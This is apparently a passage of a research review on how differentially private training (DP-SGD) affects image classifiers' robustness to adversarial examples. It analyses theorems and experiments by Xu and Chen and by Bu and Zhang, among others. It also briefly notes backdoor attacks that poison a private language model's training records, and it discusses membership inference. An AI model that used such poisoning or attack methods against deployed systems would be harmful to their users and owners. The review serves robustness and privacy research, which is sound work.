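Clipping and noise also affect a network's activations, which are the outputs of its neurons. Papernot, Thakurta and colleagues (2020) observed in *Tempered Sigmoid Activations for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* that activations can grow very large as DP-SGD training continues. ReLU allows this because its output has no upper limit.

The growth makes private training harder. If a layer receives activations z, the gradient for its weights gets longer as z gets longer. For a final layer with two classes and the usual logistic loss, the gradient's length is at most ‖z‖₂. Clipping then removes a larger fraction of each gradient, while the noise stays the same size.

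Papernot and colleagues replaced ReLU with a family of bounded S-shaped functions. The best ones were close to tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. At ε = 2.93, accuracy on MNIST rose from 96.6% with ReLU to 98.1% with tanh. Without privacy, both gave 99.0%, so the advantage appeared only under DP-SGD. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at ε = 7.53 rose from 61.6% to 66.0%.

They did not attack their networks, and large activations alone do not make a network easier to fool. Doubling every weight in a ReLU network without constant terms scales up both the scores and the effect of any change to the image, so the decision boundaries stay where they were. An attacker benefits only if the response to irrelevant changes grows faster than the gap between the scores of the correct class and the other classes. Large activations alone can, however, mask gradients. The MNIST network in these tests appears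 to have the same design as Boenisch and colleagues' custom network, on which PGD levelled off. Replacing ReLU with tanh would not remove the need to test for masking, since tanh is nearly flat for large inputs.

### A theory for two-layer networks

Xu and Chen mathematically relate noise in the weights to the loss under attack, for a simple kind of data and a small network. Each input consists of two patches of d numbers. One patch holds a feature, a fixed vector u that identifies the class. The other is random background with standard deviation ρ and carries no information about the class. Each of the two classes has a common feature and a rare one, and all four features are perpendicular to one another.

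The network has m neurons for each class. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of each patch, sets negative sums to zero and adds the two results. A class's score is the average of its m neurons' outputs. Each neuron applies the same weights to both patches, so this is a very small convolutional network.

Let ν be the standard deviation of the noise that DP-SGD adds to each coordinate of the averaged gradient. In the terms used so far, ν = σC/B. Two ratios then govern the results:

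- The feature-to-noise ratio is ‖u‖₂ / ν.
- The clipping factor is Λ = C / (‖u‖₂ + ρ√d). It estimates how much of a gradient's length survives clipping, since the denominator limits how long a gradient can be.

The first theorem limits the loss without an attack. For inputs with feature u, which make up a share s of the data, the loss is with high probability at most the sum of three terms. One is a remnant of the initial loss and shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, T. Another comes from having a limited number of training examples. The third comes from the privacy noise and is proportional to

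m / (Λ · s · feature-to-noise ratio).

Weak features, rare features and strong noise all raise this limit. In a separate theorem, the lower limit on the expected loss rises with ν² once training has run long enough, so in this model noise harms the network's performance on unmodified inputs.

The theorem about attacks, numbered 3.7, adds another term to the upper limit. If an attacker may move the input by γ, the loss exceeds the clean limit by at most a constant times

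(TC/m + √(Td) · ν/m + √d · σ₀) · γ · d^(1 − 1/p).

Here σ₀ is the standard deviation of the starting weights, and p specifies the norm, with p = 2 for Euclidean distance and p = ∞ for the maximum norm.

The proof follows an input change β through the network. The change alters a neuron's weighted sum by w · β, which is at most ‖w‖₂ · ‖β‖₂, and ReLU cannot enlarge the difference. The length of the weight vectors therefore limits the extra loss. That length is at most the starting length, about √d · σ₀, plus the distance training moves the weights. The clipped gradients can add an amount proportional to C at each step, or to TC in total if they all point the same way. The noise follows a random walk and adds an amount proportional to √(Td) · ν.

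### Weight growth and class-irrelevant noise

Xu and Chen give two reasons why training noise makes the network more vulnerable. The noise lengthens the weight vectors, so a given change to the input shifts the neurons' weighted sums further. It also makes the network respond to patterns unrelated to the class.

The second reason seems to be the essential one. In the researchers' network, too, doubling every weight would double the scores and the effect of every attack without changing any answers. Longer weights help an attacker only to the extent that the added length does not help separate the classes. Privacy noise adds length of this kind because it spreads evenly over all d directions, and only four of them carry features. In their synthetic data, d is 100, so about 96% of the noise's variance lies in directions that are useless for classification, and an attacker can change the input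 along any of them.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* describes a related trade-off between privacy and robustness in non-DP defences against model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training images from a finished network. Each percentage-point fall in successful reconstructions came with a fall of 0.31 to 5.4 points in robust accuracy, depending on the size of the perturbation. The defended networks relied on patterns that predict the class but can be reversed by a tiny change. DP noise differs because the random part of the weights does not help predict the class.

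### The clipping norm in the two limits

Substituting ν = σC/B shows how the limits depend on the clipping norm C. The privacy term of the clean loss becomes

m · σ · (‖u‖₂ + ρ√d) / (B · s · ‖u‖₂),

in which C has cancelled. In the attack term, both TC/m and √(Td) · σC/(Bm) are proportional to C. Taken at face value, the theorems would allow a larger C to make the network easier to fool while the noise does no further damage to its ordinary performance.

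However, the proof in the appendix contains a factor that the theorem leaves out. The learning rate η multiplies both the gradient term and the noise term, as one would expect, since it sets how far each step moves the weights. The theorems also assume that η is no larger than a constant divided by

(C + √d · ν) · (largest ‖u‖₂ + ρ√d).

With ν = σC/B, the first bracket is proportional to C, so the highest permitted learning rate is proportional to 1/C. Using that rate keeps ηC constant, which removes the growth with C. The growth remains only when the learning rate is fixed, as it was at 0.05 in Boenisch and colleagues' experiments. The theory therefore supports the suspicion that part of the harm they found at C = 10 came from not retuning the learning rate.

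Retuning does not always remove the effect of C, because C cancels in the clean limit only while clipping is active. Clipping multiplies a gradient by at most 1, but the formula for Λ keeps growing with C. Once C exceeds every gradient's norm, 1 should replace Λ, and the privacy term becomes mσC / (B · s · ‖u‖₂), which is proportional to C. In this range, if C is doubled and the learning rate is halved, training needs about twice as many steps, and the accumulated noise grows by a factor of √2. The noise grows further if σ is raised to keep the same privacy budget over the longer run.

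### How much the attack theorem explains

Theorem 3.7 gives an upper limit on the loss under attack. This limit rises with the noise, but the actual loss may be far lower. The paper has no matching lower limit on the extra loss that an attack causes. The lower limit on clean loss also applies under attack, since the attacker can always leave the input unchanged, but it does not show that noise widens the gap between clean loss and loss under attack.

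Another problem is that the limit comes mostly from the gradient term, which does not depend on privacy noise. With Boenisch and colleagues' settings of T = 12,000, B = 250 and σ = 1.3, and with d = 784 for the pixels of an MNIST image, the gradient term is 12,000 · C/m, about 750 times larger than the noise term of about 16 · C/m. The gradient term would still grow with C if training used clipping alone, but when Boenisch and colleagues raised C from 1 to 10 without noise, attack success hardly changed. The term also assumes that every clipped gradient points the same way throughout training, which is not true of real gradients. A limit that tracked the noise and the signal separately would describe the experiments better.

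The proof may also understate the noise term. DP-SGD adds noise of the full size to the weights of every neuron, so averaging the lengths of m weight vectors should not divide the noise by m. Without that division, the noise term would still be smaller than the gradient term in any network with fewer than about 750 neurons per class. The factor d^(1 − 1/p), however, is larger than necessary. It equals √d for Euclidean attacks, where a factor of 1 would suffice. These problems do not change how the terms depend on C, but they make the limit unsuitable for predicting how vulnerable a particular network will be.

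### Experiments with weaker features

Xu and Chen first tested their theory on synthetic data like that in the theorems, with four features of lengths 4, 2, 1.5 and 0.5. As they increased the noise, the clean loss generally rose and the differences between the four groups widened. PGD with γ = 0.02 did more damage to networks trained with more noise, but only for some groups. In another simulation, accuracy stayed high until the noise reached a certain strength relative to the feature, then dropped sharply. Attack success on MNIST had a similar pattern, changing little up to σC = 3.9 and a great deal from 6.5 onwards, although the simulation was of accuracy without an attack.

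For real images, they varied the feature instead of the noise, by shrinking the MNIST digits in the padding test mentioned above. The table gives the LeNet results for every padding ratio, along with results for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Padding ratio | LeNet, no attack | LeNet, PGD | Transformer, no attack | Transformer, PGD |
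|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 95% | 93% | 78% |
| 26% | 97% | 89% | 93% | 77% |
| 50% | 95% | 50% | 93% | 66% |
| 62% | 94% | 20% | not reported | not reported |
| 75% | 86% | 1% | 91% | 20% |

In both designs, robust accuracy drops sharply long before ordinary accuracy does. The transformer's accuracy fell by only 2 points without an attack but by 58 points under PGD. The linear example predicts this imbalance, since the network can still recognize the digit in an unmodified image, but a small, well-chosen change to the image makes the network misclassify it.

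Padding would probably hurt an ordinary network too, so the lack of one for comparison matters. The reported ratios fit a border that takes up the stated share of the image's width. At 75%, the digit would then occupy only 7 × 7 of the 28 × 28 pixels, and its Euclidean length would be about a quarter of the original. Relative to the digit, the attack would be about four times as strong for any network, private or not.

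A test with unequal classes has the same gap. The researchers trained on 3,000 images of each digit except 5 and varied the number of fives. With 3,000 fives, the network classified 97% of them correctly, with or without an attack. With 500, it classified 93% correctly without an attack and 83% under PGD, and with 100, 71% and 60%. The theory predicts that a smaller share s weakens learning under noise, but an ordinary network also learns less from 100 examples than from 3,000. On CIFAR-10, padding could hardly make the private network more fragile, because its robust accuracy was only 3% even without a border.

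### A setting in which noise helps

Gradient noise does not always make a network learn worse features. In *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied similar data, in which one patch carries a signal identifying the class and the other is random. They proved that adding noise can greatly improve accuracy on new inputs. Their algorithm adds Gaussian noise to the gradient over the whole dataset at every step, without clipping.

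The result depends on the neurons' activation function, which is almost flat for small positive inputs and a straight line with slope 1 above a threshold. A neuron that responds only weakly to the signal starts on the flat part, so it receives almost no gradient. When the random patches are much longer than the signal, ordinary training pushes neurons over the threshold by fitting the random patches of individual training examples. The training loss then falls, the gradients shrink, and the network never learns the signal. Shi and colleagues proved that in this case the training loss can become arbitrarily small while the network still misclassifies at least 11% of new inputs.

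Added noise perturbs the weights enough to push some neurons over the threshold for the signal too. The signal then grows quickly because all the training examples share it, whereas each random patch appears in only one. With a suitable noise level and early stopping, the error on new inputs is at most 1%.

In a simulation with 1,000 training examples and patches of 2,000 numbers, training with and without noise worked equally well when the random patch was weak. When the random patch had a standard deviation of 0.3, accuracy was 100% with noisy training and 95% without. At 0.5, it was 95% with noisy training and 75% without. The proof requires patches of more than 10¹⁴ numbers for a network and dataset of this size, so the benefit also occurs outside the theorem's conditions.

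However, the noise in the simulation may have been too weak for strong privacy. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the paper's formula gives an ε of about 10 after ten steps and about 42 after 100. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence that noise can help learning than that strong privacy can.

Xu and Chen regard the two theories as complementary, with noise helping in very high dimensions and harming in moderate ones. The activation function may matter as much as the dimension. Ordinary ReLU, which Xu and Chen analyse and Tursynbek and colleagues used in their LeNet, has slope 1 for every positive input, so a neuron with a positive input is never on a flat stretch that noise could move it off. Shi and colleagues also measured error only on unmodified inputs, and a network can do well on those even if its weights contain noise that an attacker could exploit.

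## When private models are as robust as ordinary ones

Bu and Zhang (final version 2023) make the main case against the idea that differential privacy itself makes networks easier to fool. They argue that robustness depends on the clipping norm C and the learning rate η, and that the values that give the highest accuracy on unmodified images may work poorly under attack. They support this with a theory of linear classifiers and experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 face photographs.

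### A classifier with one number to learn

In the theory, each input consists of d numbers. Each number has mean μ and standard deviation Kρ in the positive class, and mean −μ and standard deviation ρ in the negative class. K is greater than 1, so the positive class is more spread out. The two classes are equally common.

A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and an intercept b, and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. All d numbers have the same distribution, so the best classifier weights them equally, whether the aim is accuracy or robustness. Bu and Zhang therefore set every weight to 1 and train only b.

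An attacker who may change every number by up to γ can shift their sum by dγ towards the wrong side. The share of errors under this attack is

½ · Φ((b − d(μ − γ)) / (√d · ρ)) + ½ · Φ(−(b + d(μ − γ)) / (K√d · ρ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The first half counts errors on the negative class, the second half errors on the positive class. The intercept that minimises the total is

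b_γ = (K² + 1)/(K² − 1) · d(μ − γ) − K · √(4d²(μ − γ)²/(K² − 1)² + 2dρ² ln K/(K² − 1)).

Setting γ = 0 gives b₀, the most accurate intercept without an attack. As γ grows, b_γ falls. The attack shifts both classes by the same distance, but relative to each class's spread, that distance is K times as large for the negative class. The robust boundary therefore lies farther from the negative class than the boundary at b₀ does.

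For example, when d = 2, μ = 1, ρ = 0.2 and K = 4, the most accurate intercept is 1.09. Its error is 0.19% without an attack and 0.58% under an attack with γ = 0.1. The best intercept for that attack is 0.96, which lowers the error under attack to 0.44% but raises the error without an attack to 0.23%.

### How clipping can lower the intercept

During training, positive examples push b up and negative examples push it down. At the robust intercept, more of the positive class lies near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, and those examples produce large gradients. Without clipping, the positive class therefore has the larger total effect and moves b up towards b₀. With a small enough clipping norm C, every gradient is clipped to length C, so two classes of equal size push b equally in opposite directions and training can settle at the robust intercept.

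This argument is incomplete because, if every gradient has length C, the gradients' effects on the intercept b cancel at every value of b, so training doesn't favor the robust value. In practice some gradients are shorter than C, and these determine where b settles. When Bu and Zhang simulated DP-SGD on 10,000 points, b came close to the optimal value for γ = 0.075, but the privacy guarantee was weak, with ε = 15.

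The argument also leaves out the privacy noise because the noise adds variance to the gradient without changing its average. Any benefit must then come from clipping, so non-private training with the same clipping would also have it.

### Theorems 2 and 3

Theorem 2 states that if private training finds an intercept b_DP < b₀, there is some perturbation size γ* > 0 at which the private classifier has the lowest error of all linear classifiers. This follows because b_γ falls continuously from b₀ without bound as γ grows, so it must equal b_DP at some γ*.

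Theorem 3 fixes γ in advance. It assumes that

(K² + 1)/(2K) · γ < |μ − γ| + |μ|

and that b_γ < b_DP < b₀. Under attack, the private classifier then makes fewer errors than the most accurate classifier, though more than the most robust one. Any other intercept that makes fewer errors than b_DP on unmodified inputs makes more under attack. Bu and Zhang call this Pareto optimality, meaning that no alternative is better on both measures. In the example above, the first condition holds for γ below 0.64. Both theorems extend to Euclidean attacks if γ/√d replaces γ.

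These theorems involve privacy only in their assumption about where b_DP lies, so any intercept in the same range has the same properties, whether or not its training was private. Theorem 2 also does not establish whether γ* is a practically relevant size. In the example, an intercept below −0.49 is optimal only for γ above 1, which is enough to move an average member of one class past the midpoint between the two classes.

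The larger limitation is that training learns only the intercept. Every weight is fixed at 1, so the weights contain no noise for an attacker to exploit. Bu and Zhang expect an analysis with all parameters trainable to be challenging. *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private* (Hayes, Balle and Kumar, 2022) studied private adversarial training on linearly separable data and reached a less favourable result. Private optimisation added a term that depends on the number of input dimensions, which made a robust model harder to learn.

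### CIFAR-10 with pretrained features

For CIFAR-10, Bu and Zhang used a set-up from Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh. SimCLRv2, a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, turns each image into a list of features. DP-SGD then trains one linear layer that maps the features to the ten classes. ImageNet is public, so only the linear layer needs privacy protection.

The attack was PGD with 20 steps in the maximum norm. One group of networks used Tramèr and Boneh's settings, which were chosen for accuracy. For the other group, Bu and Zhang searched for the settings with the highest robust accuracy at γ = 2/255. The private networks below have ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

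| γ | Private, tuned for accuracy | Private, tuned for robustness | Ordinary, tuned for accuracy | Ordinary, tuned for robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.87% | 89.69% | 94.55% | 94.29% |
| 2/255 | 33.21% | 81.05% | 59.56% | 79.79% |
| 4/255 | 0.16% | 68.85% | 15.99% | 53.56% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 39.63% | 0.00% | 8.14% |

Retuning raised the private network's accuracy at γ = 2/255 from 33% to 81% and lowered its accuracy on unmodified images by about three points. The privacy guarantee stayed the same, although ε covers a single training run and not the search for good settings.

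Whether a private network is more robust than an ordinary one depends on what they were tuned for. When tuned for accuracy, the private network was much easier to fool, with an implied attack success rate of 64% at γ = 2/255, compared with 37% for the ordinary one. When tuned for robustness, the private network had the lower rate, 9.6% compared with 15.4%, but it was also 4.6 points less accurate without an attack.

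The private network led by 15 points at γ = 4/255, but the search had optimised both networks for 2/255, and other settings might have suited the ordinary network better at the larger size. Under Euclidean attacks, with settings from a separate search, the ordinary network was slightly ahead at γ = 0.25 (82.91% against 82.12%) and the private one was clearly ahead at γ = 0.5 (71.99% against 63.32%).

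### Robustness falls as the learning rate rises

Bu and Zhang also varied only the learning rate, using automatic clipping, which here rescales every gradient to length 1. The next table gives accuracy without an attack ("clean") and under PGD at γ = 2/255 ("robust"). The private networks again have ε = 2.

| Learning rate | Private, clean | Private, robust | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
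| 1/512 | 83.42% | 73.40% | – | – |
| 1/256 | 84.36% | 75.45% | – | – |
| 1/128 | 87.33% | 78.92% | – | – |
| 1/64 | 89.45% | 81.03% | – | – |
| 1/32 | 90.76% | 80.96% | 94.23% | 79.32% |
| 1/16 | 91.76% | 78.87% | 94.31% | 79.57% |
| 1/8 | 92.50% | 72.77% | 94.38% | 74.18% |
| 1/4 | 92.54% | 58.29% | 94.46% | 66.20% |
| 1/2 | 92.70% | 26.97% | 94.60% | 55.87% |
| 1 | – | – | 94.39% | 46.00% |
| 2 | – | – | 94.21% | 41.75% |
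| 4 | – | – | 93.84% | 45.21% |
| 8 | – | – | 93.77% | 46.55% |

As the learning rate increased from 1/64 to 1/2, the private network gained 3 points of clean accuracy and lost 54 points of robust accuracy. Between 1/8 and 1/2, robust accuracy fell from 73% to 27% while clean accuracy hardly changed, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the drop.

The ordinary network's robust accuracy also fell, from nearly 80% to about 42%, so a high learning rate is harmful even without privacy noise. The theory of the intercept cannot explain this, because ordinary training does not clip. One possible explanation, which Bu and Zhang did not test, is that a linear layer first learns the strong patterns in its features and only later the weak ones, which need large weights and are easy to reverse with a small change. With a low learning rate and a fixed number of epochs, training would end before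 the layer relied much on the weak patterns.

They recommend a small clipping norm and a large learning rate, which is also the usual advice for accuracy. Their results suggest more specifically that the product ηC should be small, since only this product matters when DP-SGD clips every gradient. In the sweep, ηC equals the learning rate. The accuracy-tuned private network had C = 0.1 and η = 4, so ηC = 0.4. The appendix gives two different pairs for the robust network. One is C = 0.25 with η = 0.0625, so ηC = 1/64, and the sweep at that value closely reproduces the robust network's results. The other, C = 0.0625 with η = 4, is probably a misprint, because it gives ηC = 1/4, where robust accuracy in the sweep is only 58%. The robust network's ηC therefore seems to have been about 26 times smaller than the accuracy-tuned network's.

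### How this fits the MNIST attacks

Boenisch and colleagues raised the clipping norm C from 1 to 10 at a fixed learning rate η, which multiplied ηC by ten. The learning-rate sweep on CIFAR-10 increased the same product by raising η. In both cases, the private networks became much easier to fool even though the privacy budget did not change.

In the CIFAR-10 sweep, the gradient signal grew along with the noise because automatic clipping rescales every gradient, whereas raising C to 10 on MNIST probably added mainly noise.

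Bu and Zhang mapped clean and robust accuracy over a grid of C and η. The best results lay along a diagonal, and a small step away from it could sharply reduce robust accuracy while clean accuracy stayed about the same. Varying C at a fixed η moves a network off this diagonal. The MNIST attacks therefore show that a large C is dangerous when the learning rate isn't adjusted, but not how robust a network with C = 10 would be with a suitable learning rate.

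### Noise still does harm at fixed settings

Bu and Zhang conclude that DP training itself does not worsen robustness, but their results support a narrower claim. For each dataset in the next table, they kept C, η and the batch size the same for all three private networks, so a smaller ε meant more noise. They took these settings from Tramèr and Boneh, who had chosen them for accuracy, with C = 0.1 throughout. The table gives accuracy under PGD. Perturbation sizes written as fractions of 255 are in the maximum norm, and the others are in the Euclidean norm.

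| Dataset and attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 92.87% | 93.41% | 93.64% | 94.55% |
| CIFAR-10, γ = 2/255 | 33.21% | 57.80% | 68.90% | 59.56% |
| CIFAR-10, γ = 0.5 | 12.76% | 40.97% | 54.53% | 35.95% |
| MNIST, no attack | 98.01% | 98.32% | 98.50% | 99.24% |
| MNIST, γ = 16/255 | 77.67% | 80.28% | 85.82% | 82.06% |
| MNIST, γ = 1 | 63.95% | 73.32% | 77.08% | 66.58% |
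| Fashion-MNIST, no attack | 85.95% | 86.60% | 86.74% | 89.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST, γ = 4/255 | 69.75% | 72.60% | 74.72% | 64.46% |
| Fashion-MNIST, γ = 0.5 | 46.09% | 54.30% | 59.23% | 25.21% |

More noise lowered robust accuracy in every row. On CIFAR-10, lowering ε from 8 to 2 reduced accuracy by less than one point without an attack and by 36 points under attack at γ = 2/255. Tursynbek and colleagues found the same imbalance on MNIST.

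Yet at ε = 8, the private network did better than the ordinary one under every attack in the table, so something in private training also helps. Clipping is the most likely candidate. In Boenisch and colleagues' experiments, clipping at C = 1 without noise made both architectures harder to fool with the Boundary Attack at size 2. Bu and Zhang's comparison doesn't include a network with clipping but no noise, and their ordinary networks also used a learning rate ten times lower, so the cause can't be determined from the table. If clipping helps and noise harms, a private network can be more or less robust than an ordinary one, depending on which effect is larger.

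The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST results are especially useful because DP-SGD trained every layer of a small convolutional network. On MNIST, the ordinary network did slightly better than all three private ones at low perturbation sizes, for example 97.88% against 95.78% to 97.13% at γ = 4/255. On Fashion-MNIST, the private networks did better at every size tested, even at ε = 2.

Later papers interpret this evidence differently. Cresswell states that DP-SGD models tend to be less robust and attributes this to slower convergence, which leaves decision boundaries less smooth. Xu and Chen say Bu and Zhang's finding holds for pretrained models under certain settings, but object that the linear theory does not carry over to real networks, whose loss is neither convex nor smooth. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* cites both the results showing harm and the favourable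 ones without choosing between them.

A small clipping norm C is not enough by itself to make a private model robust. Xu and Chen also used C = 0.1 to train a CIFAR-10 network, and its accuracy fell from 58% to 3% under PGD. They tried several learning rates but did not report searching for ones that made the network more robust.

### What the attacks could have missed

Bu and Zhang tested their networks with FGSM, PGD, Auto-PGD and the Basic Iterative Method, which is similar to PGD but starts from the original image. All four attacks use gradients, and none of the tests used the Boundary Attack, Square Attack or examples transferred from another network, so the results do not rule out gradient masking.

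Masking may have inflated the measured robustness of the ordinary networks more than that of the private ones. On Fashion-MNIST at γ = 4/255, Auto-PGD lowered the ordinary network's accuracy to 53.4%, 11 points below the PGD figure, and the accuracy of the private network with ε = 2 to 67.1%, less than 3 points below. The better attack therefore increased the private network's lead from about 5 points to about 14. Masking might also explain the slight recovery of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at learning rates of 4 and 8, since high learning rates can produce very large scores.

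A more basic uncertainty concerns what the CIFAR-10 attack changed. Bu and Zhang leave unclear whether PGD altered the pixels of each image or the features that SimCLRv2 had computed from it. Two details point towards the features:

- At γ = 4/255, the Basic Iterative Method, PGD and Auto-PGD left identical accuracies, 68.85% for the robustly tuned private network with ε = 2 and 53.56% for the ordinary one. Such agreement is natural if the attacker changes the direct inputs of a linear layer, where the best change is easy to find. It would be surprising for attacks that had to work through a deep network.
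- An ordinary ResNet-50 in the same comparison dropped to 8.66% under a Euclidean change of 0.25, while the ordinary SimCLRv2 classifier tuned for accuracy kept 72.63%. Nobody had trained SimCLRv2 to resist attacks.

If the attack changed features, the CIFAR-10 figures measure how sensitive the linear layer is to its inputs. They would not show that the whole system resists small changes to a photograph, and the comparison with ResNet-50 would be invalid.

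If PGD changed pixels instead, its step size of 0.1 was too large. That is almost 13 times the limit of 2/255, so the attack could only jump between the extremes of the permitted range. Auto-PGD adjusts its step size, so its results would be a better guide to robustness.

### Faces, with every layer trained

The CelebA experiments are closer to how an engineer might use DP on personal photographs. Bu and Zhang fine-tuned all layers of a ResNet-18 (11 million weights) and a vision transformer (6 million), both pretrained on ImageNet, to detect whether a person is smiling. They used C = 0.1 and an adaptive optimiser, and did not search carefully for robust settings.

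| Network and attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no attack | 80.10% | 85.10% | 88.48% | 91.91% |
| ResNet-18, maximum norm, γ = 2/255 | 1.26% | 0.47% | 1.03% | 1.19% |
| ResNet-18, Euclidean norm, γ = 0.25 | 47.02% | 56.92% | 57.40% | 66.89% |
| Transformer, no attack | 92.30% | 92.33% | 92.09% | 92.87% |
| Transformer, maximum norm, γ = 2/255 | 1.42% | 2.02% | 10.35% | 0.08% |

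Bu and Zhang write that the private networks were almost as robust as the ordinary ones, if not more so. At γ = 2/255 this is true mostly because PGD fooled nearly all of them on nearly every image. At 4/255 no network's accuracy was above 0.01%. Attacks that almost always succeed can't show a difference between training methods. The transformer with ε = 8 is a partial exception at 2/255, with 10% accuracy against 0.08% for the ordinary transformer.

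The weaker Euclidean attack succeeded more often against the private versions of the ResNet, Bu and Zhang's largest network, than against the ordinary one. The implied success rates are 41%, 33% and 35% for the private networks and 27% for the ordinary network. Robust settings might have changed this result, as they did on CIFAR-10.

Bu and Zhang remark that networks with every layer trained are much more vulnerable here than the linear layers on CIFAR-10. Training more layers exposes more weights to noise, but that cannot explain why the ordinary ResNet, which was trained without noise, also fell to 1%. A difference in what the attacks changed, pixels in one experiment and features in the other, would explain why both the private and ordinary networks were more vulnerable.

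In *Characterizing the Training Dynamics of Private Fine-tuning with Langevin diffusion*, Ke, Hou and colleagues (2024) found in both theory and experiments that training every layer privately can also distort pretrained features. They did not measure whether the distorted features are easier to attack, but this is another reason not to assume that results for a single trained layer hold for a whole network.

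### Pretraining on public data

Bu and Zhang list public pretraining, along with C and η, as a factor that reduces the loss of accuracy and robustness. A pretrained model already has good features, so private training has less to learn and may need fewer noisy steps.

Xu and Chen prove that this benefit depends on how closely the public data resemble the private data. In their model, a two-layer network learns one feature for each class during pretraining, and the private data contain the same features rotated by an angle. A larger angle means a higher loss at the start of private training. If that starting loss exceeds the loss of a randomly initialised network, pretraining can be worse than no pretraining.

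They tested the idea by pretraining on upright images and then privately fine-tuning and testing on rotated ones:

| Rotation | MNIST | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 70% | 91% |
| 22.5° | 97% | 59% | 66% |
| 45° | 94% | 51% | 43% |
| 67.5° | 94% | 49% | 37% |

The ResNet started 21 points ahead of the small network and ended 12 points behind it. These accuracies were measured without an attack, so they do not show how robustness changes. They do suggest caution about Bu and Zhang's CIFAR-10 results, because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both contain photographs of everyday objects. A hospital that fine-tunes an ImageNet model on scans faces a much larger difference between pretraining and fine-tuning data.

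### Larger models and other kinds of data since 2025

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 train a model with DP and then attack its inputs at test time. Xu and Chen did so, but only with small image classifiers.

Some recent work on differential privacy and robustness is less relevant to this question than its titles suggest. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) certifies a transformer's predictions by adding noise just after the layer that encodes image patches. This is the PixelDP approach, which does not make the training data private. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses DP-SGD, with σ = 3 and C = 1 on a pretrained ResNet-18, but defends against changes to the test image by adding noise at prediction time.

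For language models, research has concentrated on privacy and on the quality of the text:

- *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) tests whether attackers can extract training data from privately fine-tuned models or identify the records used. It compares training all the weights with methods that train only a small share of them.
- Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, fine-tuned five language models on three collections of text at four levels of privacy. Stronger privacy made the generated texts at least 77% shorter and at least 9% less grammatical.

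Research on medical applications has a similar gap. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review of the field, mainly covers attacks that try to identify training records or reconstruct patients' data. According to the review, few studies test their defences at several values of ε, which makes it hard to see how protection changes with the strength of privacy.

Waheed and colleagues' backdoor attacks on a private language model depended on poisoned training records. There appears to be no published test of an attack that changes only the input to a language model trained with DP.

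The image results do not transfer directly to text, because an attacker cannot change a word by 2/255 and must replace, insert or delete whole words or parts of words. Privacy noise may also be distributed differently. If fine-tuning trains only a small share of the weights, noise reaches only those weights, as it reached only the linear layer on CIFAR-10. Such models might therefore lose less robustness than models trained with DP throughout, but nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

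*VaultGemma* (2025) presents an openly released language model with one billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the start on the same data mixture as the non-private Gemma 2 models. Researchers could compare their robustness by attacking them with the same altered prompts, but the Gemma 2 models are larger, so size could also explain any difference.

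## Training methods that aim at privacy and robustness together

In the experiments so far, researchers trained for privacy and left robustness to the choice of clipping norm and learning rate. Other groups have tried to build both goals into training. The natural starting point is adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial examples. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training examples, while adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss near each example:

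minimise over θ: (1/N) · Σ max over ‖β‖ ≤ γ of L(θ, xᵢ + β, yᵢ).

The inner maximum can't be computed exactly for a deep network, so the trainer approximates it by running an attack such as PGD on every image in the batch, then updates the weights using the attacked images. With 40 PGD steps, each update takes about 41 gradient computations instead of one.

### What adversarial training does to privacy without DP

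In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) measured how much such training leaks by running membership inference attacks on the trained networks. They reported the membership inference advantage, which is twice the amount by which the attacker's accuracy at telling training records from others exceeds 50%. It is 0 for an attacker who guesses and 1 for one who is always right.

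All six defences tested made membership inference easier. Three train on adversarial examples, and three minimise a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The attacker's advantage was up to 4.5 times as large as against undefended networks on Yale Face (a set of portraits), up to 2 times on Fashion-MNIST and up to 3.5 times on CIFAR-10.

This happens because the defence trains the network to keep its answer constant in a region around each image, but only for images in the training set. Each training record therefore shapes more of the network's behaviour, and the network treats training images differently from new ones. One published robust CIFAR-10 classifier was 99% accurate on its training images and 87% on test images, a gap of 12 points, compared with 5 points for an ordinary classifier.

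Other methods of reducing leakage without DP also lose robustness as they gain privacy. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* found this trade-off in three defences against model inversion and suggested that newer defences, which block the attacker's gradients, might avoid it. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) tested several of these newer defences with attacks adapted to them and found the same trade-off.

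None of these defences has a formal privacy guarantee. DP-SGD bounds what any membership attack can reveal, whatever the training loss, so it can in principle limit the leakage that Song and colleagues found. However, it is difficult to include altered copies of the data in DP-SGD without using more of the privacy budget.

### Averaging over copies before clipping

Suppose a trainer makes 16 altered copies of each image and treats every copy as a separate example. One person's record then contributes 16 gradients, each clipped to a length of at most C. If they all point the same way, removing that record can shift the sum by as much as 16C, so the noise must be 16 times as large to give the same privacy guarantee.

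De and colleagues avoided this cost by changing the order of operations. They were working with ordinary data augmentation, meaning random crops and mirror images, but the procedure suits any kind of copy:

1. Make K altered copies of each record in the batch.
2. Compute the gradient for every copy, and average the gradients that come from the same record.
3. Clip this average to length C.
4. Sum over the records and add noise, as in ordinary DP-SGD.

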